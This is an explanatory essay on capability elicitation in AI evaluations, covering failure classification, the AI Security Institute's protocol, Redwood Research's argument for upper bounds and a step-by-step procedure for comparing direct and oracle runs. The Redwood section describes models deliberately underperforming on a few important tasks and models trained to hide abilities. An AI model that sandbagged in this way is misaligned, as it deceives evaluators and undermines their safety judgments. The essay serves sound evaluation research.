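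METR's guidelines list some signs that a failure is spurious. An attentive person without special knowledge should be able to spot and correct the failure, and it should recur in the same direction, as when a model always gives up too early. An arithmetic slip that makes the answer too high on one question and too low on the next has no consistent direction. These signs are reasonable, but METR describes its guidelines as informed guesses and had not tested whether the groups of failures behave as expected.

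A failure caused by missing knowledge can be spurious or real. METR treats it as spurious if the same short text could supply the missing fact in every prompt, as with today's date. The failure counts as real if the fact is needed only for a particular task, as with the Cockcroft-Gault formula. An oracle run supplies such task-specific facts on purpose, which is fine as long as the evaluator does not report the result as the model's unaided ability.

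An evaluator comparing direct, step-by-step and oracle runs has to treat failed replies the same way in each. Repairing them only in the oracle run raises only that run's score. Sorting the failures is safer when the person doing it doesn't know which run each reply came from, although a long supplied document can be hard to hide.

### The AI Security Institute's protocol

Deciding such questions in advance leaves less room for bias. *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* (July 2025) describes a checklist that researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models for risks, use to do this. The protocol cites research in which better elicitation improved performance as much as training with 5 to 20 times more computing power would have.

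The checklist asks researchers to establish a suitable baseline, choose a specific type of analysis and run a pilot study. For the three-run comparison, the baseline would be a direct prompt refined with as much effort as the other two. A pilot of a few questions can reveal parsing errors and cut-off replies before they affect thousands of answers. Researchers must also keep test data out of development, fix glaring failures, give the model appropriate tools and try every prompting technique that could help.

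The institute's researchers report both negative and positive results, mainly so that colleagues do not repeat failed work. This also helps readers judge a gain, because a prompt that adds 4 points is less impressive if 19 others added nothing.

Grosse-Holz and Jorgensen describe how the institute had earlier split its questions. The researchers took worked examples from a training set, compared techniques on a validation set, and ran only the chosen techniques on the test set. They tuned the techniques separately for each model and averaged the grades of several answers to each question, typically five.

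For a similar split, NAAIMES suggests that evaluators explore freely with 2 to 5 questions, tune on 70 to 80% of the rest and keep 20 to 30% for the final result. That final set is too small for many comparisons. On a benchmark of 100 questions, it would have about 25, and a score of 40% would have a standard error of nearly 10 points. NAAIMES calls the percentages a rule of thumb and notes that the absolute size of the tuning set usually matters more. To measure differences between four runs, it makes more sense to keep most of the questions for the final test.

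### When elicitation gives an upper bound

Like an oracle score, the best score an evaluator finds by tuning prompts is normally only a lower bound. *When does capability elicitation bound risk?*, from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, examines what it would take to claim an upper bound, which a developer needs in order to show that a model is safe.

A developer can have a team of testers estimate what a model's potential users could achieve with it. If the testers have more skill and time than those users, their best result is a plausible upper bound. That bound no longer holds when better methods appear, so the developer has to repeat the test.

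The other part concerns the model, which might perform better in use than it did in the test. If the testers relied on prompts, Redwood's argument for a bound has three steps:

1. The developer lists the ways in which the model might underperform, such as deliberate failure, reluctance to do harmful tasks, or imitating people when a less human method would work better.
2. Training the model to be helpful on all kinds of tasks, including harmful ones, has removed most of these habits. This is plausible for habits that appear on many tasks, because training will have encountered them.
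3. Whatever habits remain are unlikely. The difficult case is a model that fails on purpose on only a few important tasks, since general training might never touch that behaviour.

If the developer cannot support the last step, they can instead train the model directly on the kind of task in question. They must then assume that any underperformance on the test tasks would also appear on the training tasks, that the training signal penalises it, and that training removes it.

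Each assumption can fail. If ten dangerous tasks are split evenly between training and testing, a model might underperform on only one, which might be in the test set. The training signal fails if people cannot demonstrate or recognise the model's best strategy. On RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, AI agents checked their score about eight times as often as human experts did, so training them to copy people could make them worse. Even a good signal may not remove the behaviour if there are too few examples.

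Developers can test elicitation methods on models they have trained to hide an ability. This shows whether elicitation recovers an ability they already know about, but not whether it would find one that nobody has seen. Redwood concludes that how well elicitation works is an empirical question, which seems right, since none of the three steps follows from the others.

The direct and oracle scores are both lower bounds on what the model can achieve with the best prompts, so the difference between them, the oracle gain, can be too high or too low. Suppose the best possible prompts would give 50% without the information and 85% with it, a gain of 35 points. An evaluator who finds the best oracle prompt but only reaches 40% without the information will report a gain of 45 points. One who finds the best prompt without the information but only reaches 75% with it will report a gain of 25 points.

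### A procedure for a fair comparison

Equal prompting effort removes the most obvious reason for one score to fall further short of its best than the other, though the shortfalls may still differ. For a test with 1,000 questions, 20 on each of 50 formulas, the comparison could go as follows.

1. **Write down the claim.** The evaluator decides whether the scores should represent a default prompt or the best prompt found, and which differences between runs will count as the result.

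2. **Separate the questions by formula.** Ten formulas (200 questions) serve for tuning and the other 40 (800 questions) for the final test. Splitting individual questions at random would put the same formula in both sets, and worked examples from the tuning set could then give it away.

3. **Prepare all four cells.** These are reasoning off and on, each with and without the oracle information. The evaluator checks the information for leaks and confirms that reasoning is really off where it should be.

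4. **Fix everything else.** All cells use the same model version, provider, tools, sampling settings and number of attempts. The two cells with reasoning share a length limit generous enough that almost no reply reaches it. The scoring accepts the same answer formats throughout.

5. **Tune equally.** After a pilot on about five tuning questions, the evaluator tries eight prompts for each cell on the whole tuning set and keeps the best of each. The final test begins only when this is finished, and the report includes the prompts that did not help.

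6. **Add control text.** Irrelevant text of the same length as the oracle information replaces it in two further runs, with reasoning off and on. A control with the right layout but false content can be useful too. When Hu, Potetz and colleagues supplied wrong answers to the preliminary steps, 10 of their 12 models still improved on cognitive tasks, perhaps because the text showed them which steps to take.

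7. **Repeat each question.** Five answers per question in six runs make 24,000 answers. Standard errors should allow for the grouping by formula as well as the pairing of questions.

8. **Examine changes in both directions.** For each question, the evaluator compares how many of the five answers were correct with the oracle information and with the control text. A rise from 0 or 1 to 4 or 5 is a clear gain, and the reverse is a clear loss.

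The evaluator should then read a sample of the clear gains and all the clear losses. A gain may come from a reply that repeats a number in the supplied text, which suggests leakage. A loss may occur because the prompt supplied one version of a formula and the answer key used another. In that case, the model followed its instructions. The evaluator should correct the supplied formula and rerun every question that uses it in all six runs.
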